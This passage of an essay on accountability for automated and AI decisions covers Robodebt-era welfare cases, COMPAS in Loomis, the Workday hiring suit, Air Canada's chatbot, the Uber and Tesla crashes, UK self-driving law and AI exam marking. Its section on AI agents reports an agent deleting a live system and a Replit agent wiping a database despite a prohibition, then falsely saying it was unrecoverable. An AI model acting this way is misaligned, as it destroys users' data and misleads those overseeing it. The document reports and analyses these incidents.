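The cabinet stayed on as caretaker after it resigned, and its prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next government too, which weakens what looks like the strongest answer in any of these cases. Three politicians gave up posts individually. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister, had resigned in December 2019. In January 2021, Eric Wiebes left the cabinet at once and Lodewijk Asscher stepped down as leader of the Labour Party. Prosecutors decided the same month not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. A cabinet that resigns together treats itself as what Bovens would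 call a single actor, and nobody has to work out what each minister knew.

The families got at least €30,000 each. The data protection authority fined the tax authority for its use of nationality data, a fine that moved money from one part of the state to another.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

A sentencing judge is in a much better position to question a machine's output than a benefits official is. The judge hears one case at a time, the defendant's lawyer can argue with him, and he has to give reasons in public. *State v. Loomis* shows what one court required of a sentencing judge.

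Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, in connection with a shooting. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, the program used in Lima and colleagues' bail experiments, which rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis in 2013 to six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge a score whose maker kept the calculation secret, and that the score described people like him, rather than him as an individual.

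The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016 but limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge may consider a score when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but it can't be the deciding factor. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report containing a score must include warnings to the judge, including that the method is secret and that some studies suggest it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

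This clearly makes the judge answerable for the sentence. The rule about independent reasons is also stricter than anything the lecturer faced when he signed off the student's 38. Under it, he would have had to say what in her script justified a fail. But a person who has seen a score can usually find reasons that agree with it, and a warning about bias doesn't remove the score's influence. The judge said afterwards that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS. That may be true, but he couldn't check it, just as a lecturer who has seen the tool's mark can't check what mark he would have given without it.

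The Wisconsin judges thought it enough that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record for mistakes, although this wouldn't have told him whether the program weighed that information sensibly. The federal court in Houston took secrecy more seriously the following year.

### The applicant and the software vendor

Derek Mobley is Black, over 40 and disabled. He says employers who use Workday's recruitment software have rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

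Suing Workday was an unusual choice because American discrimination law mainly covers employers. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let the case continue. She ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but might be an agent of the employers, since they had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting some applicants and passing others on. The law treats an employer's agent as an employer. She distinguished software that takes part in choosing from software that only applies the employer's criteria. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so she hadn't decided that Workday was an agent or that its software discriminated.

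Workday denies both. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each one decides which features to switch on. If courts accept this argument, applicants will have to pursue employers one by one without knowing which of them used the scoring, because employers don't usually disclose it in rejection emails.

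The case is still at a preliminary stage. Lin has dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. In June 2026 she let most of an amended version of the suit proceed, including claims under California law by people who live elsewhere. On 10 November Workday asked her not to let potentially millions of applicants sue as a class, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 who had joined the age claim. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

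If it succeeds, Mobley's case would let job applicants hold the software vendor responsible as well as the employer. Mills reports that since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, so it refused the refund. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

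Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt, a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada also said that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. In February 2024 it awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

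Universities may be tempted to use the airline's second argument. A department could tell the student that the correct marking criteria were online and that she should have noticed that 38 was wrong. The tribunal's answer would apply to her case too, because the institution that chose the tool had to check it.

### How long an answer took

The table shows the time from the harm until a body with authority first said what had gone wrong or who was responsible.

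| Case | Harm | Official answer | Time | Where the answer came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | From July 2015 | Royal Commission, July 2023 | 8 years | A body, then more payment; two officials found corrupt in 2026 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Eindhoven families, 2014 | Parliamentary report, December 2020 | About 6 years | A body (the cabinet resigned), payment and three politicians |
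| *Loomis* | Sentence, 2013 | Supreme court ruling, July 2016 | About 3 years | A person, the judge, whose reasons the court accepted |
| *Mobley* | Lawsuit filed in 2023 | None by late November 2026 | More than 3 years so far | Nobody yet |
| *Moffatt* | November 2022 | Tribunal decision, February 2024 | 15 months | A body, with a payment |

Some of these dates are arguable, because Robodebt's first refunds came about three years before the Royal Commission's report and the Dutch ombudsman had criticised the Eindhoven case by 2017. Earlier dates wouldn't change the order much. Moffatt had one company to deal with, a statement he could show the tribunal, and a forum where he didn't need a lawyer. The welfare schemes involved several departments, ministers who had moved on, and documents that only an official inquiry could get. Applicants who go through Workday also don't know whether a machine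 scored them.

In the finished cases, responsibility was mostly assigned, but slowly. Paying was easier than explaining, because a government can refund an unlawful debt without establishing what anyone knew. Blaming a particular person was hardest. This is roughly what Matthias's critics would predict, since the obstacles were misleading advice, inadmissible evidence and the number of people involved. Robodebt's averaging was plain arithmetic, and although the Dutch model was self-learning, much of the harm in that case came from a rule.

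Delay still matters, because some people died before Australia admitted that they owed nothing. Like the education cases, these became public, so they are weak evidence about ordinary mistakes. Robodebt harmed far more people than England's grades did, but its letters went to people individually, and many of them were poor. A student who wrongly fails an exam is in a similar position unless her university has something like the tribunal in Moffatt's case, which is cheap to use and can order a remedy.

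### When the system acts by itself

In most of these cases an institution still had to act on the software's output, by sending a bill or passing a sentence. AI agents remove that step, because they carry out a series of actions towards a goal without someone approving each one. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) discusses two failures involving such agents.

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon used its coding agent, Kiro, to fix a fault in a service that shows customers their costs. The agent deleted the live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. The company required two people to approve such changes by human engineers but had not extended the rule to agents. Also in 2025, an agent from the company Replit wiped a customer's database while he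 had forbidden changes, then wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the data.

Medsker and Virmani see Amazon's engineer as a moral crumple zone who took the blame for something no human could have prevented. Nobody could have stopped the agent midway, but somebody could have limited its permissions beforehand, and Medsker and Virmani themselves trace the deletion to permissions that a person had set. Amazon therefore correctly explained when the mistake happened, but its account of who made it was too narrow, because whoever was responsible for the approval rule had left the gap.

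If a university let an agent enter marks, email students and cancel the enrolments of those who failed, a student wrongly given a mark of 38 might lose her place before anyone read her script. No lecturer would have signed off the mark, so nobody could be asked how long they had spent checking it. Whoever gave the agent the power to cancel enrolments would have to explain why it needed that power.

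The university would also need a record of what the agent did, made at the time by something other than the agent. Robodebt's victims waited years for documents that officials had withheld, and Replit's agent immediately gave a customer a false answer.

Medsker and Virmani recommend giving agents as few permissions as the task allows, preferring actions that people can undo, and building the limits into the system instead of writing them into its instructions. Under those limits, the university's agent could propose removing a student but could not remove her. A person would have to do that, and it would again be unclear whether that person had really looked at the script.

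## How responsibility is allocated after crashes of automated vehicles

The safety driver in a self-driving test car has much the same job as the lecturer with 120 proposed marks. Both have to notice a rare mistake by a system that is usually right, and may have to answer for it if they don't. Investigators, prosecutors, juries and legislators have dealt with this problem on the roads for about a decade, and their answers differ widely.

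### Six levels and a handover

SAE International, an engineering body that writes standards for the motor industry, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Do the rest of the driving and watch the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watch the road constantly and step in without being asked |
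| 3 | Drives in certain conditions, and asks for help when it can't go on | Take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions, and stops safely by itself if it has to | Nothing, while those conditions last |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

Most disputes concern Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the system takes over the steering and braking that would otherwise keep drivers alert, and they have to supervise it, which people do badly when little happens. At Level 3, drivers may look away, so it matters a great deal how much warning they get before they have to take over. United Nations rules for one Level 3 system, which keeps a car in its lane on motorways, give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself.

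A lecturer who signs off a tool's marks is like a driver using Level 2 automation, except that the driver has the road in front of him and the lecturer sees a script only if he opens it. A tool that decided most marks and sent the lecturer the scripts it couldn't handle would be closer to Level 3. Software that marks a weekly quiz with no sign-off is roughly Level 4.

The levels of driving automation describe how a system's makers intend it to be used, but drivers may use it differently. Someone who plays with a phone in a Level 2 car is treating it as Level 3, and the car will not give the warning to take over that a Level 3 car would.

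### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo with Uber's driving system, which had been in control for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Investigators combined the car's log with video of Vasquez.

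| Seconds before impact | What the system did | Where Vasquez was looking |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane, and planned to steer round her | Down |
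| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency, and held back from braking for one second | Down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | At the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control when Vasquez turned the wheel | At the road |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. The system had tracked her for over five seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object that was either stationary or moving along the next lane. Uber's engineers had also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

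Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. When the system detected an emergency, it waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over, and it didn't alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Uber relied on Vasquez to brake hard when doing so would only make a collision less severe.

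Uber had also removed two protections. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off because both companies thought the two systems' radars and braking commands might conflict. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its own braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Until the autumn of 2017, each car had also carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber reduced this to one, which let it put more cars on the road.

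Vasquez had a clear view. A police officer driving the same car on the same road at night could see a person in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the data showed she hadn't touched it. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone and the show was only playing on her own phone on the passenger seat.

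The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers as contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk. It also called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber had a camera pointed at every driver but rarely checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings.

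The NTSB does not assign blame, and the law prevents people from using its reports as evidence when they sue for damages. People are more likely to tell investigators what went wrong when the report can't be used to sue them, which is close to Waller's reason for admiring air traffic control. But the rule also meant that anyone suing Uber over Herzberg's death could not use the most thorough explanation of it as evidence.

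### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and ended its testing in Arizona (Meyer, 2019). The local prosecutor's office had a conflict of interest because it had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor of another Arizona county. In a one-page letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. Her decision removed the conflict, so she sent the case back for the first office to consider charges against anyone else.

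That left Vasquez, whom prosecutors charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber left her alone in the car. The prosecutor said her one job was to keep her eyes on the road.

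Elish's term, the moral crumple zone, only partly fits this outcome. Vasquez had far more control than the term implies, since she needed only to look up, and it is hard to argue that she was blameless. But Uber knew that safety drivers used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them, dismissed nine and retrained the rest, and it also removed the second person. Uber's conduct and hers both bear on who was at fault, but only hers reached a criminal court.

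Lawyers have also argued about what Uber could reasonably ask of her. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, describes the car as Level 3 and asks whether anyone in her seat could be expected to respond instantly. A Level 3 car should ask the driver to take over, and this one did so a fifth of a second before the impact. However, Uber had told its drivers to supervise continuously, as a Level 2 system requires, with their hands hovering above the wheel.

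### Benavides v. Tesla

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors had to decide separately whether to charge the company and the driver. A civil jury can divide fault between a company and a driver, as one in Miami did in August 2025.

According to Electrek, George McGee was driving his 2019 Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary of the court's opinion, notes that Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked car.

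Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla after settling with McGee. They argued that the car was defective because it lacked a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

The jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee, the driver, and 33 per cent on Tesla, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. The jury valued the harm at $129 million, of which Tesla owes about $43 million. Tesla doesn't have to pay McGee's share of about $86 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone. Tesla therefore owes nearly twice the value of the whole harm, although the jury thought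 it less at fault than McGee.

Kiener would say that responsibility for a death can't be divided among the people who caused it, but the jury was dividing damages, which is easier. It assigned the driver the larger share, which fits research showing that people blame a driver more than the car when both make mistakes, though this driver probably deserved the larger share.

Tesla took a considerable risk in going to trial. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, and that many similar cases had ended in dismissal or settlement. *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* (Lincoln Daily News) quotes Tesla's statement after the verdict that the plaintiffs had blamed the car "when the driver – from day one – admitted and accepted responsibility". In a motion after the trial, Tesla argued that the judge should not have let jurors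 hear Elon Musk's statements or evidence about other crashes.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set aside the $243 million verdict against Tesla, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, and on 9 November 2026 was still asking it to cancel the award (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026), so the final sum is uncertain.

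### What the appeal is about

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports Tesla, makes a serious case for the company in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The Chamber argues that McGee was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator himself, which overrode the car's safety features. Florida law judges a product by the technology available when it was made, and in 2019 the three missing features were neither standard nor widely available. Some would also have added risks, since a car that brakes for objects beside the road may brake unnecessarily and get hit from behind. Uber gave much the same reason for delaying emergency braking. According to the Chamber, the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one safety technology without adding several more, so other makers will add none.

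*Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' answer that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was. The best point in Tesla's brief, that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, may be right, but it doesn't answer this argument. A driver who expects no help from his car has a stronger reason to leave a dropped phone on the floor. If Autopilot made McGee less careful, Tesla contributed to the crash even though its car was as well equipped as any other. How much less careful it made him is a question of fact, and appeal courts are usually reluctant to reopen a jury's answer to that kind of question. The punitive damages are more likely to be overturned, because Tesla argues that Florida law forbids them where a product met the industry's standards.

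By the plaintiffs' reasoning, a vendor of marking software couldn't avoid responsibility by pointing to a contract that requires lecturers to verify every mark if its brochure had given them a reason not to check.

### A driver on trial without the company

In December 2019, eight months after the Key Largo crash, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in Gardena, near Los Angeles, and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter. Newsday reports that this is believed to be the first felony case against someone using a partly automated driving system. Riad pleaded no contest in 2023, and a judge gave him two years' probation and later ordered him to pay $23,000 to the victims' relatives.

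Riad and McGee were using the same product, and each ran through a junction with Autopilot on. The criminal court had to decide only what Riad had done and could not assign Tesla a share of the blame. In the civil case Tesla was a defendant, and the jury saw internal evidence that the plaintiffs had obtained with the help of a data expert. So whether a company answers for a crash in the United States depends heavily on who brings the case and in which court. Benavides Leon's family were able to spend years suing, which a student with a wrong mark is unlikely to do.

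### Britain's attempt to decide in advance

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is designed to settle these matters before a crash. It works roughly as follows.

1. The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally with nobody watching it or the road in order to step in. The principles for judging safety must aim at a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.
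2. Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This company answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives, and must have the money and competence to do so.
3. If the vehicle needs a person who can take over, the person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" while the system is driving. He is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. He remains responsible for matters such as insurance and being fit to drive.
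4. If the system needs him, it issues a transition demand, a clear signal to take control within a set period. His immunity lasts until that period ends or he takes over. After that he is responsible in the same way as any driver.
5. Where a vehicle has no user-in-charge, as with a driverless taxi, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to prove anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame, and refuse to pay an owner who tampered with the software or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

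Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway and drifts into a motorcyclist while its owner reads a newspaper. The owner commits no driving offence, and his insurer pays the motorcyclist. The regulator can fine the authorised company or order it to change the software or put right the harm it caused. If the company gave the authorities false safety information or withheld safety information from them, it may have committed a crime, which becomes more serious if someone dies. If the car had issued a transition demand and the owner had kept reading after the period for taking over ran out, he could be prosecuted, although the car should still have tried to stop safely.

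This arrangement addresses some of the worries about responsibility gaps fairly well. Nobody has to show who could have predicted the drift, because the authorised company agreed to answer for the driving when it applied. Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check" is similar, although under the British scheme a company signs, and it must meet conditions first. The arrangement does not settle whether the company deserves blame.

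But the immunity would not have helped Vasquez, McGee or Riad. All three had to watch the road, so none of their cars was "self-driving" under the Act. Drivers in Britain who must watch a Level 2 system that hardly ever goes wrong will remain as exposed to liability as these three were. The Act addresses part of the problem by letting ministers restrict terms such as "self-driving" to authorised vehicles, and by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

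Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the main scheme needs further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027, and that small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses could begin in spring 2026.

### Germany and California

Germany has built on an older rule that makes a vehicle's keeper, normally its owner, liable for injuries the vehicle causes on the road, whether or not the keeper was at fault. Compulsory insurance covers this liability. The driver is also liable unless he can show he wasn't at fault. In 2017 Germany allowed drivers of highly automated cars to turn their attention away from the road, provided they stay ready to take over when the system prompts them or when they obviously must. The law requires the car to record whether the driver or the system was in control, and it raised the maximum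 compensation for injuries from €5 million to €10 million. A 2021 law allowed driverless cars in approved areas. Each needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the system off remotely or approve a manoeuvre, and the keeper must insure that person against liability.

German law requires insurance for the person who remotely supervises an automated vehicle, because legislators expected that the supervisor might be blamed for a crash. The insurance protects her savings, but it does not protect her from prosecution or from damage to her reputation in the press.

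Police in California initially had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. In September 2025 officers in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and found that their forms were designed for human drivers. Under a law that took effect in July 2026, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The company must pass it to the state's motor vehicle department, which can restrict or suspend its permit. The notice isn't a fine, so a company could tolerate a few of them. The notices may be most useful as a record, because many notices about the same junction would reveal a fault that separate tickets to human drivers would not.

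### Why users might pay as a group

All these laws need a justification for making people pay when they have done nothing wrong. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2015) reach one for fully driverless cars by ruling out the alternatives.

Making manufacturers liable for every crash might keep automated cars off the market. If the cars would save lives, that would harm people as well as the manufacturers' business, so manufacturers should face enough liability to make them improve their cars but not so much that they give up. Another option is to require the person inside to watch and intervene. That is fair while people can still spot dangers that the car misses. But someone who almost never has to act will not be ready in time, and the duty would exclude some of the people who would benefit most, such as those who cannot drive because they are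 frail or blind.

The remaining basis for holding users responsible is their choice to travel in a machine that might hurt somebody. If 100,000 people own the same model, and ten of the cars injure someone in one year, those ten owners did nothing the other 99,990 didn't. Making only the ten answer for the injuries would hold them responsible for bad luck. All the owners imposed the same small risk on other people, so Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin conclude that all should share the cost, through a tax or compulsory insurance. If each injury costs €500,000, every owner would pay €50.

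This resembles the reply to Matthias that a department can expect about eighty serious errors a year without knowing which students will suffer them. But Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin treat the group's contribution as payment for a risk its members were entitled to take, not as a sign that they did wrong.

One objection to sharing the cost of crashes among users is that manufacturers could pay instead and add €50 to the price of each car. Owners would bear the same cost, but a company that made a safer car could charge less than its rivals. Sharing the cost among users gives safer cars this advantage only if insurers charge more for dangerous models. A shared fund also doesn't help anyone who wants an explanation. The lorry driver in Kiener's example would still owe the child's parents an answer after the insurer had paid them. If 100,000 owners shared the cost, it isn't obvious which of them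 would give that answer.

### From collisions to marks

When AI is used for marking, the departments that adopt a tool impose the risk, as users of automated vehicles do, and students are exposed to it, as pedestrians are. A department could contribute a small part of the time it saves to a fund for re-marking. Setting aside 30 seconds for each of its 4,000 scripts would provide 33 hours, enough to re-mark 100 of them. Identifying which 100 to re-mark is harder, and this is where exams differ most from roads.

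| | Roads | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| How people learn of an error | The collision is usually obvious | Often they never learn of it |
| What counts as an error | Hitting someone, with some argument about who caused it | A mark that careful examiners would reject, and they disagree |
| Evidence | Sensor logs, video, police and safety investigators | The script, and whatever the vendor records |
| Error rates | Crash reports, compared with miles driven | None, unless somebody re-marks a sample |
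| First payment | A compulsory insurer | Nobody in particular |
| Who stands behind the system | In Britain, an authorised company | A vendor, under a contract with the university |
| Repair | Often impossible | Usually cheap, if it comes in time |

Crash data exist because crashes are hard to miss. Herzberg's death led to four public investigations or reviews, counting those by the police and prosecutors, and the NTSB could reconstruct the crash to a fraction of a second. When student work that deserves a 62 is marked 38, nobody investigates unless the student objects, and if it is marked 55, the error may go unnoticed.

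A university can make its own data by re-marking a random sample, but it needs a large one. If the tool gets 2 per cent of scripts badly wrong, a sample of 200 would take 67 hours to re-mark and would turn up about four errors, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent. If twenty universities that used the same tool each re-marked 200 scripts and pooled the results, they would expect about 80 errors and could put the rate between roughly 1.6 and 2.5 per cent. By contrast, American regulators have required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Keeping a log is easier than re-marking. The tool could store its version, its first mark, any change to that mark, and how long the lecturer had the script open. A comparable record in the car would have saved a good deal of argument about what Vasquez was looking at. Lecturers might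 dislike being timed as much as safety drivers dislike cameras, and they would have more reason to if managers used the times to judge them.

Insurance would transfer less well to education. A school could buy cover for claims about wrong marks, and an insurer that charged more for unreliable tools would do some useful checking. But motor insurance works because victims know they have been hit, whereas a student may not know that a mark is wrong. Cover that pays only when a student proves an error would rarely pay out, and its low price would make a bad tool look safe. A duty to search for errors therefore has to be in place before insurance is introduced.

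A school can't license a vendor. It can use a careful contract to impose some of the duties a licensed entity would have, but a contract can't create a regulator with the power to withdraw the tool from every school at once.

The rule on immunity is the easiest to copy, because it needs only a decision by the department. Britain frees the person in the seat from responsibility for the driving only when nobody expects him to watch. Similarly, if a tool is good enough to mark the quiz alone, the department can say so, stop asking for the lecturer's signature and answer for the marks itself. If the tool isn't good enough for the essays, the lecturer has to check its marks and needs time to do so. For scripts in between, the tool could issue something like a transition demand by sending him the script unmarked. He would then be responsible for the mark because he gave it himself, without seeing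 a suggested one. The weakness, as in Tempe, is that a system can hand over only when it detects a problem, and Williamson's warning about unreliable confidence levels applies here too.

Nothing could undo the harm to Herzberg, but a re-mark can undo most of the harm from a wrong mark if it comes before other people act on that mark. Once the student's place has gone to someone else, or she has spent a year in a job she didn't want, the university is closer to the position of a driver who can't undo the harm from a collision.

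Driving also differs from marking in a way that insurance and licensing do not address. A pedestrian wants the car not to hit her and has no reason to care whether a person or a computer braked, so she should prefer computers if they brake better. Defenders of professional judgement think a student is owed more than a correct mark, because she wrote the essay for somebody to read.

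## Whether the law can settle in advance who answers in education

The law on student complaints in England and Wales assumes that a person has read the student's exam script. Section 12 of the Higher Education Act 2004 bars an independent body from reviewing a complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment". If an examiner reads an answer and gives it 38, the body can't decide that it deserved 62. Parliament passed that rule 18 years before ChatGPT came out. Legislators wrote the newer rules on personal data and AI with machines in mind, but those rules are also hard to apply to a lecturer who signs off a machine's mark.

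### A mark that no outsider may question

The independent body is the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). According to the OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)*, a judgement is academic only if it concerns something on which an academic expert's opinion is essential, such as a mark, a degree class or the adequacy of feedback. It isn't enough that an academic made it. The OIA can still examine whether the university followed fair procedures, what the facts were, how the university weighed the evidence and whether anyone was biased.

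Jim Dickinson argued in Wonkhe in October 2026 that a student who can't argue that her answer deserved 62 may still be able to argue that nobody judged it. On his account, the protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view, and the OIA can investigate who or what decided the mark because that is a question of fact. Universities that adopt AI marking could therefore lose their usual reason for refusing an appeal.

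A university might reply that its academics exercised judgement when they tested and chose the tool. But that was a judgement about the tool, and the student is complaining about her mark. Dickinson's argument looks sound for a script that nobody opened, but it is weaker if the lecturer read the script after seeing the 38 and agreed with the mark. He would then have formed a view, which the law would protect as fully as if he had never seen the tool's mark, even though the Greek experiment suggests that teachers in his position leave harsh marks too low.

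The student also needs a way to show what the lecturer did. In a case from the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), an MBA student complained that the feedback on a dissertation was too generic and that a detection tool had identified part of the feedback as AI-generated. The university denied using AI and said that its markers worked from a template. The OIA found it reasonable to trust the marker's account over the detector's result, noting that two people had marked the work and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment. It treated the complaint about feedback quality as a challenge to academic judgement, and the student lost.

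That defence works when the marker can say he didn't use AI. Once a department openly has a tool propose the marks, the lecturer has to describe what he did with the 38 it proposed. Records of how long he had the script open would help the OIA check his description, but the department may not have them.

Few complaints have tested this. The OIA's *Casework note* reports that it has received few complaints about AI, almost all from students accused of using it. In such cases the university has to prove its accusation. The OIA upheld one complaint from a student who received a zero after Turnitin, a widely used checking service, flagged the coursework and the university questioned the student about it.

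If the student with the 38 won, the OIA would probably recommend that an examiner mark her script properly. She needs that, but it might come too late. Dickinson reports in *Students lose procedural rights in the OIA’s drive for simplicity* that complaints in 2025 took an average of 99 days to reach the OIA after the university had finished with them. The OIA then normally aims to decide within 90 days of having all the information. At that pace, a student whose university rejected her appeal at the end of August would get an answer in early March, halfway through the year she had been trying to join.

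The OIA has proposed a new scheme whose rules would define academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the appropriate expertise can make. This would help the student, since "someone" implies a person rather than a marking model. But the draft also halves the time limit for complaints to six months and replaces the 90-day target with a promise to act as soon as the OIA reasonably can. The OIA's *Scheme Consultation* (2026) has closed, and any revised scheme should take effect in autumn 2027.

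Some universities' own rules require human judgement in marking. Guidance from the London School of Economics (LSE, 2025) allows AI tools to help with marking but not to replace human academic judgement in determining marks. Under a rule like this, a lecturer who signs off a mark without reading the script has broken procedure, which gives the student a clear ground for complaint that the OIA can consider. It also gives the university a clear person to discipline, whether or not it gave the lecturer time to follow the rule.

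### When a proposed mark is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must take steps to protect the person. For contracts and consent, these include letting the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

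Organisations could once get round this by having a person approve each result. In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

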